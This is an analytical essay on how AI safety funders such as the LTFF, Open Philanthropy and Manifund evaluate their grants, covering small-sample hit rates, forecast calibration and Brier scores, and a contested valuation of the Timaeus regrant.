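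Small samples are a particular problem under hits-based giving. If one grant in 50 is a hit, the chance that a sample of 23 grants includes none is 0.98 to the power of 23, or 63%. Most reviews the size of Sempere's would therefore find no hits, even if the fund was choosing as well as it hoped to. If a review did find one, the apparent rate of one in 23 would be more than double the true rate.

If one grant in 20 is a hit, the chance of finding none is 31%, and if one in 10 is a hit, it is 9%. If only one in 50 is a hit, a reviewer would need to look at about 150 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

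Sempere's categories would also hide an extreme success, because his top grade ranges from projects that went slightly better than hoped to ones that transformed the field. One reader pointed out that the table is consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the value, and that this grant could be among those rated "not as successful as hoped for". Another reader proposed adding a category for extreme successes, and thought all that mattered was whether any grant belonged in it.

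People drew opposite conclusions from the same table. Sempere at first found the success rate disappointing, then reflected that the fund might have been taking the right amount of risk. One reader's immediate reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. The table doesn't show how large the successes were, so readers can't use it to judge whether the fund took the right amount of risk.

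A larger review could do better. The LTFF made about 820 grants in its lifetime. A hit rate of one in 50 would mean about 16 hits on average, and a rate of one in 100 would mean about eight. Reviewers could usually tell these rates apart by agreeing on what counts as a hit and then searching for hits, without grading all 820 grants.

### Whether to name the grantees

In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2021) considered publishing all of his grant evaluations, all but the most embarrassing, only the positive ones, two with the summary table, or the summary table alone. He chose to publish the table and the evaluations of Miles, a fairly public figure, and Matyuhin, a private individual whose permission he sought. He showed the full version to some of the LTFF's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful.

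He kept the rest private mainly out of consideration for the grantees. Someone who took a grant and produced nothing may already feel bad about it, and a public verdict could make others treat them worse. Most such grantees had probably taken a reasonable risk that failed. The evaluations were also speculative, and a wrong one would hurt the grantee most. He later counted two significant errors in 24 evaluations, so about one grantee in twelve might have had to answer a seriously mistaken public judgment. A commenter added that people might stop applying for grants if they expected strangers to review them afterwards, and that this would affect speculative funds such as the LTFF most.

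The arguments for publishing are also strong. Sempere published only two evaluations, both of grants that did at least as well as expected, so readers of the review can't see any grant he considered a failure or tell how strict he was. They also can't correct his errors, and few of the grantees and colleagues who would have been most likely to spot them saw what he had written. Donors who hoped to learn which kinds of grants go wrong got only the general patterns he described.

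Some of the harm comes from the way a reviewer publishes. A harsh evaluation of one person looks like an attack, but the same evaluation attracts less attention in a list of 20. A reviewer can send drafts to the grantees first, which catches factual mistakes but takes a lot of time. A reviewer can also let each grantee veto publication. Grantees with bad results would use the veto most, so the reviewer should at least report how many used it.

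A reviewer can also be careful when they find no output from a grant. If a quick search doesn't turn up a promised book, the author may have given up or fallen seriously ill, so it is fairer to write "I found nothing" than "the grant failed". If seven out of ten grants in a round leave no trace, the reviewer can say more bluntly that most of them probably didn't work.

In the discussion under *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, one donor suggested that the funds could report spending by category, for example that they had spent $100,000 in a quarter on the mental health of individuals. That would let donors object to a type of grant without knowing who received it. The person who replied liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even a broad category. That wish is understandable in a small fund, where a category with only two people in it could reveal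 who they are.

Organisations have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals, particularly if they ask the public for money. They can answer criticism, and they usually have more than one project.

### The video game

In *Review of Past Grants*, the forum user Nicolae (2024) looked for a video game that the LTFF had funded with $100,000. Nicolae chose this grant because it went to a company, Lone Pine Games, rather than an individual. The game was supposed to explain the stop-button problem, which is the difficulty of making an AI system that people can switch off. Nicolae could not find it, and found that the studio's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which the studio had since abandoned.

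Nicolae complained that the money had produced nothing anyone could find, and that the game would have been a poor use of $100,000 even if it had been released, because Miles had already explained the problem clearly in two videos in 2017. Nicolae wrote that the same sum could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations.

A donor deciding where to give should make the comparison with children's lives, but it doesn't help to judge the fund's decision. The LTFF had promised its donors that it would spend their money on the long-term future, so it couldn't have spent it on malaria nets or eye surgery. Its managers should have compared the game with the other applications they had in July 2022.

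The manager who handled the application conceded that the grant had turned out badly, but still thought games were a promising way to explain safety ideas. In his experience, most early-stage projects of this sort fail, and $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent software engineer at market rates. Good opportunities had also been extremely hard to find during the funding boom of 2022. The fund had not tied its instalments to results.

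His defence works better against the complaint about the game's value than against the complaint that there was no game. Nobody can predict whether a game will change minds, so a hits-based funder may reasonably pay for several that don't. But a funder should be much better able to predict whether a studio will finish a game. One commenter made this distinction and suggested that if many of the fund's creative grants had produced almost nothing, the fund had a vetting problem. Another, otherwise sympathetic to the fund, guessed that the application should not have cleared even the low bar of 2022. If so, the fund was wrong to approve the grant, whatever the studio went on to produce.

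A finished game would have been hard to evaluate too. The commenters discussed *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which an AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One participant knew of nobody who had started technical safety work because of it, and took this as a reason to doubt the whole genre. Another knew several people who had first met safety ideas through the game, and thought it had probably been worth more than $100,000. They agreed about the audience but disagreed about what reaching it had achieved, and people might disagree about the Miles videos in the same way.

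The game was only one grant, and Nicolae picked it. Nicolae's more serious charge was that there were numerous other cases, many of them worse: creators who made almost nothing while the fund was paying them, people who needed a lot of money to change careers, and independent researchers with no papers. Nicolae gave no names or numbers, so readers can't assess the charge. The fund's chair asked for the list to check it against the progress reports, and said that a large mismatch would be a reason for the fund to explain its grants better. The check would have been useful because it would have shown how often projects that seemed unproductive to outsiders had in fact produced something.

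### How much rigour to expect

Nicolae thought that donors expected analysis comparable to that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for estimating how cheaply global health charities can save a life. The manager emphatically rejected this, writing that nobody has such analysis for work on the long-term future and that anyone who claims to is lying. He said donors who want it should give to global health instead of the LTFF.

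A second LTFF manager explained the gap. The fund's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million, so the LTFF could not put nearly as much effort into each one. There are no randomised trials of ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, and it is often unclear whether a project will help or do harm. The manager described the fund's job as providing seed funding, after which larger funders could take over the projects that worked.

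Sempere's own experience supports them to some extent. In his shallow evaluations of organisations working on the long-term future, he tested how far he could get with a quantified format. He listed the questions that a numerical estimate would have to answer, but did not produce numbers he could use to rank the organisations.

Sempere was more successful when he had something definite to check. He reviewed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped to found. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it recorded a worry that CSET might bring about premature regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. Sempere went through the testimony that CSET's staff had given to Congress and concluded that they had mostly communicated carefully and with nuance. He could not tell whether the testimony had changed any policy,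 but he gave a reasonable answer to the funder's original concern using only public documents.

The manager was right that nobody can estimate the cost per catastrophe averted the way GiveWell estimates the cost per life saved. But that is no reason to skip easier checks, such as whether a game exists, which anyone can find out in a few minutes.

### Who would pay for it

*Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work*, an entry in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism, found that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants without ever publishing an assessment of their results. An earlier CEA programme, EA Grants, had distributed about $1.5 million. The person who ran it promised in 2019 to publish a write-up of the grants she had evaluated, but it never appeared. The only public assessment was a brief remark that the track record was mixed.

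Sempere's review does not contradict the finding about EA Funds, because it came from outside the organization. But the person who made that finding first heard of the review in 2024, from another commenter under Nicolae's post. Since someone who had searched for evaluations had missed it, most donors probably had too.

Managers at EA Funds were open to outside reviews. In 2021 its executive director welcomed Sempere's and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got enough votes on the forum, whatever it found, though he worried that payment might encourage reviewers to write what the fund wanted to hear. In the discussion under *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a guest manager at the LTFF said they would love to fund such an evaluator if they thought it would do the job well. Several people with experience of this work have named the same obstacle,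 which is that people who could evaluate grants well generally prefer to make grants or do research.

In 2024 the LTFF's chair said that the evaluations the fund had commissioned were disappointing, but he gave no reasons. He said he was looking for a better approach and thought this should be a priority for the next six months. The evaluators may have done poor work, but outsiders can't rule out that the fund disliked good work, because it didn't publish the evaluations. A funder could avoid this suspicion by promising at the outset to publish whatever the evaluator delivers, along with any objections of its own. No later reviewer seems to have gone through the LTFF's grants one by one, as Sempere did, before the fund announced its closure in 2026.

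A commenter on the video game post proposed that funders spend 2% of their grant money on outside evaluation. A fund that gives away $1 million a year would then spend $60,000 over three years, which the commenter thought would pay a very competent person for the four to six months needed to review the grants from those years. Someone else considered 2% to 8% reasonable but doubted that donors would like it.

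The LTFF was much larger than the example. It paid out $5.36 million in the eleven months to March 2024, and two percent of that would have been about $107,000. Two percent of an average grant of $42,000 is $840. At the rates the commenter assumed, $840 would buy between one and two days of an evaluator's time, which is enough to read a paper and interview the researcher but not to establish what would have happened without the money.

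For most grants, an hour is enough to find out whether the grantee finished the promised work. The evaluator could spend the days saved on the few grants that might be hits, speaking to people who had used the work and to other funders who might have paid for it. The same commenter suggested that the fund record beforehand which grants it considers long shots. This would help because a fund can otherwise describe any failure as a long shot once it knows the result.

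## Funders' forecasts scored against what happened

In early 2016, Open Philanthropy staff started writing down the probability that a grant would lead to particular results. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the aim was to state the predictions already implicit in its decisions and check later how accurate they were. Open Philanthropy published its results in June 2022. No other large AI safety funder seems to have published anything similar.

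### How the forecasts work

In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On the grant's page, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

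Anyone with the center's accounts could check the spending forecast. The grant supplied only about $1.1 million a year, so it depended on how fast the center spent the grant and whether it raised other money. The reputation forecast is harder to check, because "reasonably good" is vague and one adviser's approval was enough to meet it. The grant page gives no outcome for either forecast.

Other early forecasts were easier to score. In *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that a project to turn pundits' vague predictions into numbers would convert at least five more of them by the end of 2016. But Muehlhauser (2016), then the main person responsible for improving the organisation's forecasting, admitted in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that it was encouraging predictions without much effort to make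 sure it could measure them later.

By 2022, Open Philanthropy's internal write-up for each grant had an optional table where the investigator could forecast events, giving a probability and a date for each. If Open Philanthropy approved the grant, the forecasts went into a database. The investigator later marked each one true, false or not assessed, usually while considering a renewal. Investigators and teams could then see charts of their own calibration, meaning how closely their probabilities matched what happened.

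*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the reasons for making and scoring forecasts, taken from an internal document by Muehlhauser. Checking forecasts may help people make better ones. A number is clearer than "seems likely", which could mean 55% to one colleague and 90% to another. A written forecast records what the funder expected of a grantee, which is easy to forget. Where nobody can measure a grant's impact, staff can at least check whether their predictions came true.

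### The 2022 results

Open Philanthropy staff had recorded 2,850 forecasts across all of its causes by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and investigators had marked 743 as true or false. Slightly over half (382) were true.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | 42 | 24% |
| Over 20%, up to 30% | 73 | 27% |
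| Over 30%, up to 40% | 60 | 40% |
| Over 40%, up to 50% | 151 | 46% |
| Over 50%, up to 60% | 100 | 64% |
| Over 60%, up to 70% | 130 | 66% |
| Over 70%, up to 80% | 94 | 69% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto concluded that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated, except that it was overconfident at 90% and above. That exception rests on only eight forecasts, all above 90% (forecasts of exactly 90% count in the 80–90% row), and three of them did not come true. If each predicted event had really had a 95% chance, three or more misses would happen less than 1% of the time, so the overconfidence is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

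Other rows of the table also show hints of overconfidence. Events that staff considered unlikely happened a little more often than they predicted, and events in the 70–80% row happened a little less often. After a reader pointed this out, Prieto fitted a straight line to the results. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and a lower slope means the forecasts were too extreme. His 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1, so the overconfidence could be anywhere from trivial to noticeable.

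In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, slides for a June 2022 workshop, Prieto (2022) reported no sign that the forecasts were becoming more accurate over time.

### The Brier score

Calibration alone is a weak test. About half of the events in Open Philanthropy's forecasts happened, so an investigator could have been almost perfectly calibrated by writing "50%" every time, without knowing anything about the grants.

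Forecasters also get a better Brier score if they can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The score is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a funder makes three forecasts about a researcher's one-year stipend.

| Invented forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
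| The researcher will finish a paper | 0.80 | Yes | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| A conference will accept it | 0.60 | No | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| An AI company will use the method | 0.30 | No | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.16. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the researcher had not finished the paper, that forecast's error would have been 0.64 instead of 0.04, and the funder's score would have been 0.36, worse than always forecasting 50%.

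Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217, which Prieto calls "rather modest". For comparison, he cites a score of 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and 0.150 for the community on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The comparison is rough because those forecasters faced different questions and could update their answers as news came in, while a grant investigator made one forecast and didn't update it.

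The score is more informative in parts:

0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty of outcomes) = 0.217

To calculate the parts, Prieto grouped the forecasts by stated probability, much as in the results table above. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events in each group happened. A value of 0.004 means a typical gap of about six percentage points, which is small.

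Resolution is the average squared difference between how often the events in each group happened and how often all events happened, which was 51%. If events given a 20% chance and events given an 80% chance both happened about half the time, resolution would be near zero. Resolution is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The forecasts' resolution was 0.037, roughly 15% of the maximum possible here, which is about 0.25.

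The uncertainty term depends only on the events. It is the share that happened multiplied by the share that didn't (0.51 × 0.49), which is also the score a forecaster would get by giving 51% every time.

### What low resolution means for choosing grants

In Open Philanthropy's results, forecasts in the group that includes 60% came true 64% of the time, and those in the group that includes 80% came true 69% of the time. Each group had about a hundred forecasts, so the real gap could well be larger than five points. Still, a committee comparing two grants would have been reading too much into the forecasts if it treated one investigator's 60% for a key milestone as very different from another's 80% for a comparable milestone.

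The low forecasts were more useful than the higher ones. Events that staff rated at 30% or below happened 22% of the time, compared with 59% for all other events. The low forecasts make up about a fifth of the total but account for roughly half of the resolution. Investigators were apparently better at spotting milestones a grantee would probably miss than at ranking the ones it would probably reach.

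Prieto cites Muehlhauser's explanation for the low resolution, which is that staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. People can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but they have to research each case to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto was unsure whether spending more time on each forecast would be worthwhile, since investigators have other work and calibration is useful by itself. The choice of questions may also have contributed. If staff mostly made forecasts about things they were unsure of, many of their probabilities would be near 50% however well they knew the grantee.

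The database contains forecasts only for grants that Open Philanthropy approved, after its investigators had screened out the applications they thought hopeless. The results therefore don't show that Open Philanthropy was bad at choosing grants. A grantmaker might be excellent at telling good applications from bad ones and still struggle to predict whether a good applicant will meet a specific goal, such as hiring a communications director on time.

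The Brier score is also poorly suited to hits-based giving. As Prieto notes, each forecast counts equally towards the average, and an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance. Suppose one of 50 grants will be a huge success. One grantmaker gives every grant a 2% chance of being the hit and scores 0.0196. Another gives five grants, including the eventual hit, a 20% chance each and the rest zero, and scores 0.016. The difference looks negligible, but the second grantmaker could have found the hit while funding a tenth as many projects.

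### Forecasts over longer periods

About half of the forecasts had a time horizon of two years or less, and 13% had one of four years or more. Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon, although one would expect longer-range forecasts to be less accurate.

The most likely explanation is that investigators chose what to forecast, and they may have made long-range forecasts only about things that seemed predictable. Some evidence from outside philanthropy supports this. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set the questions, accuracy fell as the horizon grew. But on PredictionBook, where users pick their own questions, longer-range forecasts tended to score better. Prieto also suggests that the number of steps in a project may matter more than how long it takes. A paper that comes out a year late isn't necessarily harder to predict than one that comes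 out on time.

Staff had been making forecasts for only six years, so none of the scored forecasts could have covered a longer period, which is short for AI safety. An investigator who can predict a center's budget four years ahead may still be unable to predict whether its research will matter in fifteen years.

### Who did the scoring

The investigator who made a forecast usually scored it too, because they were normally Open Philanthropy's main contact with the grantee and the only person who knew what had happened. But this lets investigators make their forecasting look better, perhaps without noticing, by choosing easy events to forecast or resolving doubtful cases in their own favor.

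A small share of doubtful cases could change the result. A 70% forecast adds 0.09 to the total squared error if the investigator marks it true and 0.49 if false. If investigators had generously marked about 60 such forecasts as true, or 8% of the 743, marking them false instead would raise the Brier score from 0.217 to about 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. There is no evidence that they did this, but some forecasts are subjective enough to allow it, such as "[an expert we trust] will think [the grantee's] work is 'very good'" and the one about the Berkeley center's reputation.

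Prieto considered bringing in outsiders to write, make and score the forecasts, but saw several problems. Much of the information is confidential, the events are often too specific for an outsider to understand without long conversations, and a demanding outside scorer could damage relations with grantees. These objections apply less to a small audit by colleagues, in which a second staff member could score a random sample of 50 forecasts from the files, without contacting grantees, and check how often the new scores matched the originals.

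### The forecasts without a score

Another 602 forecasts, 45% of those ready for scoring, had not been scored as true or false. Investigators had marked 115 as "not assessed" because the wording was too vague, checking would have taken too long, a condition was never met, or the grant never happened. The other 487 were overdue, many awaiting a renewal review.

Prieto warns that the 602 forecasts without scores are probably not a random sample, and it isn't obvious whether including them would raise or lower the average score. Grants up for renewal may be going better than most, in which case the scored forecasts contain too many failures. But investigators may also put off scoring forecasts that embarrass them. If the missing 602 had an average score of about 0.29, the full set would have done no better than always saying 50%. They would have to be considerably less accurate than the scored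 ones, which is possible but would be surprising.

### What the results say about AI safety

The results cover everything Open Philanthropy funded, including farm animal welfare and scientific research. None of the seven example forecasts in Prieto's post mentions AI. He reports that 75% of the focus areas that had received at least $10 million in grants scored better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. His written results don't identify the other quarter or give a separate score for AI, so readers can't tell from them how the AI team's forecasts compared with those of other teams.

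Open Philanthropy's software already produced calibration charts for each focus area, so publishing the one for AI would have taken little extra work. The chart might have included too few scored forecasts to support a conclusion, but readers would at least have known that.

Even an excellent score on forecasts about AI grants would not show whether the grants did any good, since a grantee can meet every milestone without reducing the risk from AI. Some forecasts were about Open Philanthropy's own behaviour, such as an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant. The investigator who made that forecast probably had a say in whether it came true.

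The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published a proposal for peer reviewers in government science funding to forecast a project's results and estimate the social impact of each milestone if the project reached it. Reviewers of AI safety grants could do the same, and their estimates would show which milestones they thought worth reaching. But scoring those estimates would still require someone to measure the impact.

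### Whether staff inflate their forecasts

Investigators have a reason to sound confident about grants they want approved, and a reader of Prieto's analysis suggested that this might explain the overconfidence in forecasts above 90%. Prieto replied that he wasn't sure how the forecasts affected decisions and would defer to the decision-makers, but that, as he understood it, forecasts were only one of the things they considered.

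That is somewhat reassuring, because investigators have little reason to inflate a number that nobody relies on. But it also makes the forecasts less useful. According to Prieto's slides, some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions, partly because they seemed disconnected from decisions. If Open Philanthropy had given the forecasts more weight, it would have had more reason to worry about gaming. Prieto was already "very scared" of Goodhart's law because investigators chose and scored their own forecasts, and a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it.

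The results suggest that staff did not widely inflate their forecasts. Prieto told another reader that only 2% of the forecasts were about something bad happening, so if most staff had exaggerated, events should have happened less often than forecast in almost every row of the table. Instead, events given between 50% and 60% happened 64% of the time, and events given low probabilities also happened more often than forecast. An investigator trying to sell a grant would presumably also have gone above 90% more often, but staff did that in only eight of 743 forecasts. Some people may still have inflated their forecasts and then scored them generously, which would hide the problem.

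Honest staff could also produce forecasts that were too high. If a committee favors grants with high forecasts, it will tend to approve the ones whose investigators happened to be too optimistic. Comparing forecasts for approved and rejected applications might reveal this, but the database doesn't include the rejected ones.

### Since 2022

Coefficient Giving seems not to have published any newer scores. Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official grantmaking area in February 2024. Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* that the forecasting team would also run the organisation's internal forecasting and "occasionally publish insights" from it, and gave Prieto's analysis from two years earlier as an example. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, though it says its grantmakers still often predict the outcomes of grants.

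The published scores cover forecasts that came due before the large AI grants of 2025 and 2026. As of March 2022, another 1,448 forecasts had not come due. Almost half of all the forecasts were for two years ahead or less, so many of those 1,448 must have come due since. A new analysis could cover many more forecasts than the old one and show whether staff became less overconfident after seeing their results.

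GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, has also scored its forecasts. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Their errors were similar to Open Philanthropy's: they were slightly too pessimistic about unlikely events and slightly too optimistic about likely ones. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. Some forecasts had no result because they were about GiveWell's own analyses, which it hadn't finished when the forecasts came due.

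GiveWell publishes its forecasts on its grant pages, so outsiders can read the wording and dispute the scores. It has also posted some on Metaculus and offered prizes for good comments. This makes generous scoring easier to catch, but doesn't remove the bias in scoring one's own forecasts. GiveWell planned to repeat the analysis every year, but no later one seems to have appeared.

Longview Philanthropy also makes forecasts. Its *Grantmaking* describes a process in which each recommendation to a donor includes quantitative predictions about key outcomes and the best case against the grant. Staff later check in with the grantee and assess how the grant has performed relative to their own expectations and whether they would make it again. Longview does not appear to have published any scores, but its donors receive the predictions in writing, so a donor who kept the reports and asked Longview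 what happened could easily calculate a Brier score.

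## Lists of successes, and valuing a grant by the money that followed

Funders who want to show donors that their money did some good more often list a few grants that went well than publish a scored set of forecasts, which would include their misses. Manifund, the platform that gives budgets to regrantors, has made such a list of its AI safety grants twice, and the second time it also put a dollar value on one of the grants.

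### The 2025 review

In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) discussed three regrants he admired and three he thought suited the programme less well. He had only recently joined Manifund, so he was mostly judging other people's decisions, and he said he had low confidence in his opinions.

Richardson's first favourite was $143,200 for Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, who went on to found the research group Timaeus. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland and so knew things about him that other donors didn't. The team wanted to find out in about six months whether developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was worth pursuing as a safety agenda. Richardson thought it had proved to be, and mentioned numerous papers, a conference and talks at three leading AI companies, but he admitted that he was not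 well placed to judge the research.

He also liked a $37,000 grant for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, which roughly doubled its subscribers to 51,000 and covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it. The smallest of the three grants was $9,000 towards the 2024 edition of Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research. Richardson's write-up of this grant is the most informative of the favourable ones because he reports what fell short. The new edition got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous one, and a promised glossy version for policymakers never appeared. Richardson said he would still have endorsed the grant if he had known the result in advance, but one of the two regrantors who paid for it was less enthusiastic.

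The other three grants came to $550,000 in total, nearly three times as much as his favourites.

- Epoch AI received $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. The proposal was confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that benchmarks of this kind help companies make AI more capable.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) received $250,000 for a publication now called AI Frontiers. The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, was also the head of CAIS.
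- SaferAI, a French organisation that rates how well AI companies manage risk, received $100,000. Richardson feared that it was growing faster than its fairly inexperienced leaders could handle.

Austin Chen of Manifund added a note that these were not necessarily bad grants. He meant that a donor could have supported the same organisations without a regrantor's help. AI Frontiers had launched only two weeks earlier and SaferAI had received its money that February, so Richardson had few results to look at. He was mostly judging whether each grant had been a sensible use of this programme, which he could do without knowing how the grant turned out.

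Richardson invited the regrantors to reply. Adam Gleave, who had recommended SaferAI, defended the grant, pointing out that SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy and so had few other options. Hendrycks objected to the inclusion of AI Frontiers. He said his earlier grant for a benchmark called WMDP would be a fairer example because it was similar and had had time to show results. A year later, WMDP was on Manifund's list of its best grants. A regrant can break one of Richardson's rules of thumb and still do well, so his criticisms are better read as advice to regrantors than as verdicts on the grantees.

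### The 2026 list

Manifund (2026) published its list of best regrants in a post asking donors to fund another year of the programme. Manifund itself wrote the descriptions of what the grantees did later.

| Regrant | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | Grew, then merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation |
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2M and tested an Anthropic model for signs of welfare |
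| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000, July 2023 | Built widely used interpretability tools; Bloom now leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute |
| WMDP | $190,000, January 2024 | Became the standard test of whether researchers have removed hazardous knowledge from a model |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | Went from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
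| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Grew from eight people to around forty; tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Long's case is more persuasive than Apollo's. Long is an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, and the $7,200 paid for five weeks of research when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. He later called the grant "absolutely clutch", and its connection to what he did next is easy to follow. Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, which Manifund concedes makes the case less exciting.

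To help choose the cases, Manifund asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to look through its regrants and rank the best ones in hindsight. The list consists of the agent's first five choices and its eighth. Manifund doesn't explain in the post why it skipped the sixth and seventh, or what criteria the agent used. An agent that searches public information is likely to favour grantees who are easy to find, as Sempere's quick searches for LTFF grantees did. Still, it can look at every grant in an afternoon, so Manifund could also have asked it for the worst grants, or for a grade for each one, with almost no extra effort.

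By mid-2026 the programme had made 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's index. The list covers seven of those projects, which received about 15% of the $5.1 million. Excluding money given since April 2025, most of which is too recent to judge, the share is about a quarter.

Manifund answers that giving is hits-based, so a few successes can prove the programme's value. That is correct if the successes were worth more than the whole programme cost, the grants helped cause them, and none of the other grants did serious harm. If Richardson was right to worry about the Epoch benchmark, for instance, a grant can do harm, and a few hits might have to make up for that as well as for wasted money. But the argument depends mainly on an estimate of what a hit was worth.

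### The Timaeus valuation

In a separate post, Manifund (2026) makes such an estimate by treating Timaeus as if it were a startup. It counts the early donors as investors and uses a later grant to work out how much their stake would have grown.

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including the Manifund regrants and a larger grant from SFF. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits 20% of that grant, or $32 million, to Timaeus, a return of 53 times the money raised in 2023. By this measure, the $143,000 that Manifund's regrantors put in would now be worth $7.6 million, enough to cover the $5.2 million that Manifund counts as its entire regranting budget to date.

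Coefficient Giving confirms the $160 million grant to Resolution and calls it its largest AI safety grant. But Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million is a base amount. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to others.

Manifund makes clear that the 20% is a guess. It thought roughly half of the founding team came from Timaeus, then lowered the share in case Geoffrey Irving, who runs Resolution, deserved a lot of the credit. Of the seven founders Resolution named at its launch, four came from Timaeus and three, including Irving, came from the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving's short description of the grant mentions Irving but not Timaeus. Someone who counted founders would credit Timaeus with more than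 half of the money, while someone who thought Coefficient was mainly backing Irving might credit Timaeus with 5%.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Return on 2023 donations | Value of Manifund's stake | Value using only the $108M base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 times | $1.9M | $1.3M |
| 10% | 27 times | $3.8M | $2.6M |
| 20% | 53 times | $7.6M | $5.15M |
| 50% | 133 times | $19.1M | $12.9M |

The stake repays the $5.2 million only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit. If the conditional $52 million never arrives, it needs slightly over 20%, so Manifund's own figure would no longer be quite enough. A fair-minded person could pick a number on either side of these thresholds. (How to divide credit between contributors is a large question in itself, and there are formal rules for it.)

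### Shares that nobody sold

Manifund also states two simplifying assumptions. It treats all the donations in one year as a single funding round, and it assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its "impact equity" every year. It needs the second assumption because a startup's valuation depends on the share sold as well as the amount raised. An investor who pays $1 million for 10% of a company values it at $10 million, while one who pays $1 million for half of it values it at $2 million.

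If donors had received 10% of Timaeus each year, the $599,700 given in 2023 would value it at about $6 million, and the $32 million given in 2026 would value it at $320 million, or 53 times as much. The return would be the same for any other percentage that stayed constant. If Coefficient had received 30% for its money while the 2023 donors received 10%, the return would be only a third as large, while a falling percentage would make it larger. Timaeus never sold any shares, so nobody can look up the right percentages.

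Manifund's calculation also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of an early investor's holding when a company issues new shares to later investors. Venture capitalists allow for it when they calculate their returns. If Timaeus had sold 10% every year, the 2023 donors' tenth would have shrunk to 7.3% after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their return would be 39 times what they gave, and Manifund's stake would be worth $5.6 million instead of $7.6 million. If Timaeus had sold more than about 12% a year, the stake would be worth less than $5.2 million, even with the full $160 million and the 20% share.

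Almost all of the value also comes from one decision. Coefficient gave Timaeus two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. If Manifund had done the same calculation at the end of that year, it would have found a return of about 6 times and a stake worth around $0.8 million. In the following months, nothing about the 2023 grant changed, but Timaeus joined a larger venture and Coefficient had decided to give much more. Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. With funding growing that fast, an average grantee would look like a good investment too. A fairer comparison would set Timaeus against everything else that donors funded in 2023. Manifund suggests that it might have been the best AI safety grant of that year "in these terms", and it may well have been.

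The original grant still looks reasonable. It was cheap, it went to capable people with a new idea, and a much larger funder later wanted to work with them. The claim that it paid for the whole programme is much less secure, because any one of several reasonable changes to the assumptions would overturn it.

### Whether later funding is a good measure

The valuation uses a later grant as evidence that an earlier one was worthwhile, an approach with several strengths. A grant is stronger evidence than praise, because the $160 million that goes to Resolution can't go to anyone else. Coefficient's grantmakers can read unpublished work, talk to the team and compare it with competing proposals, which a desk reviewer can't do. They are also different people from the regrantors, so their judgment is more independent than a funder's review of its own grants. And this method gives a result within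 three years, whereas the effect of the research on AI risk may never be clear.

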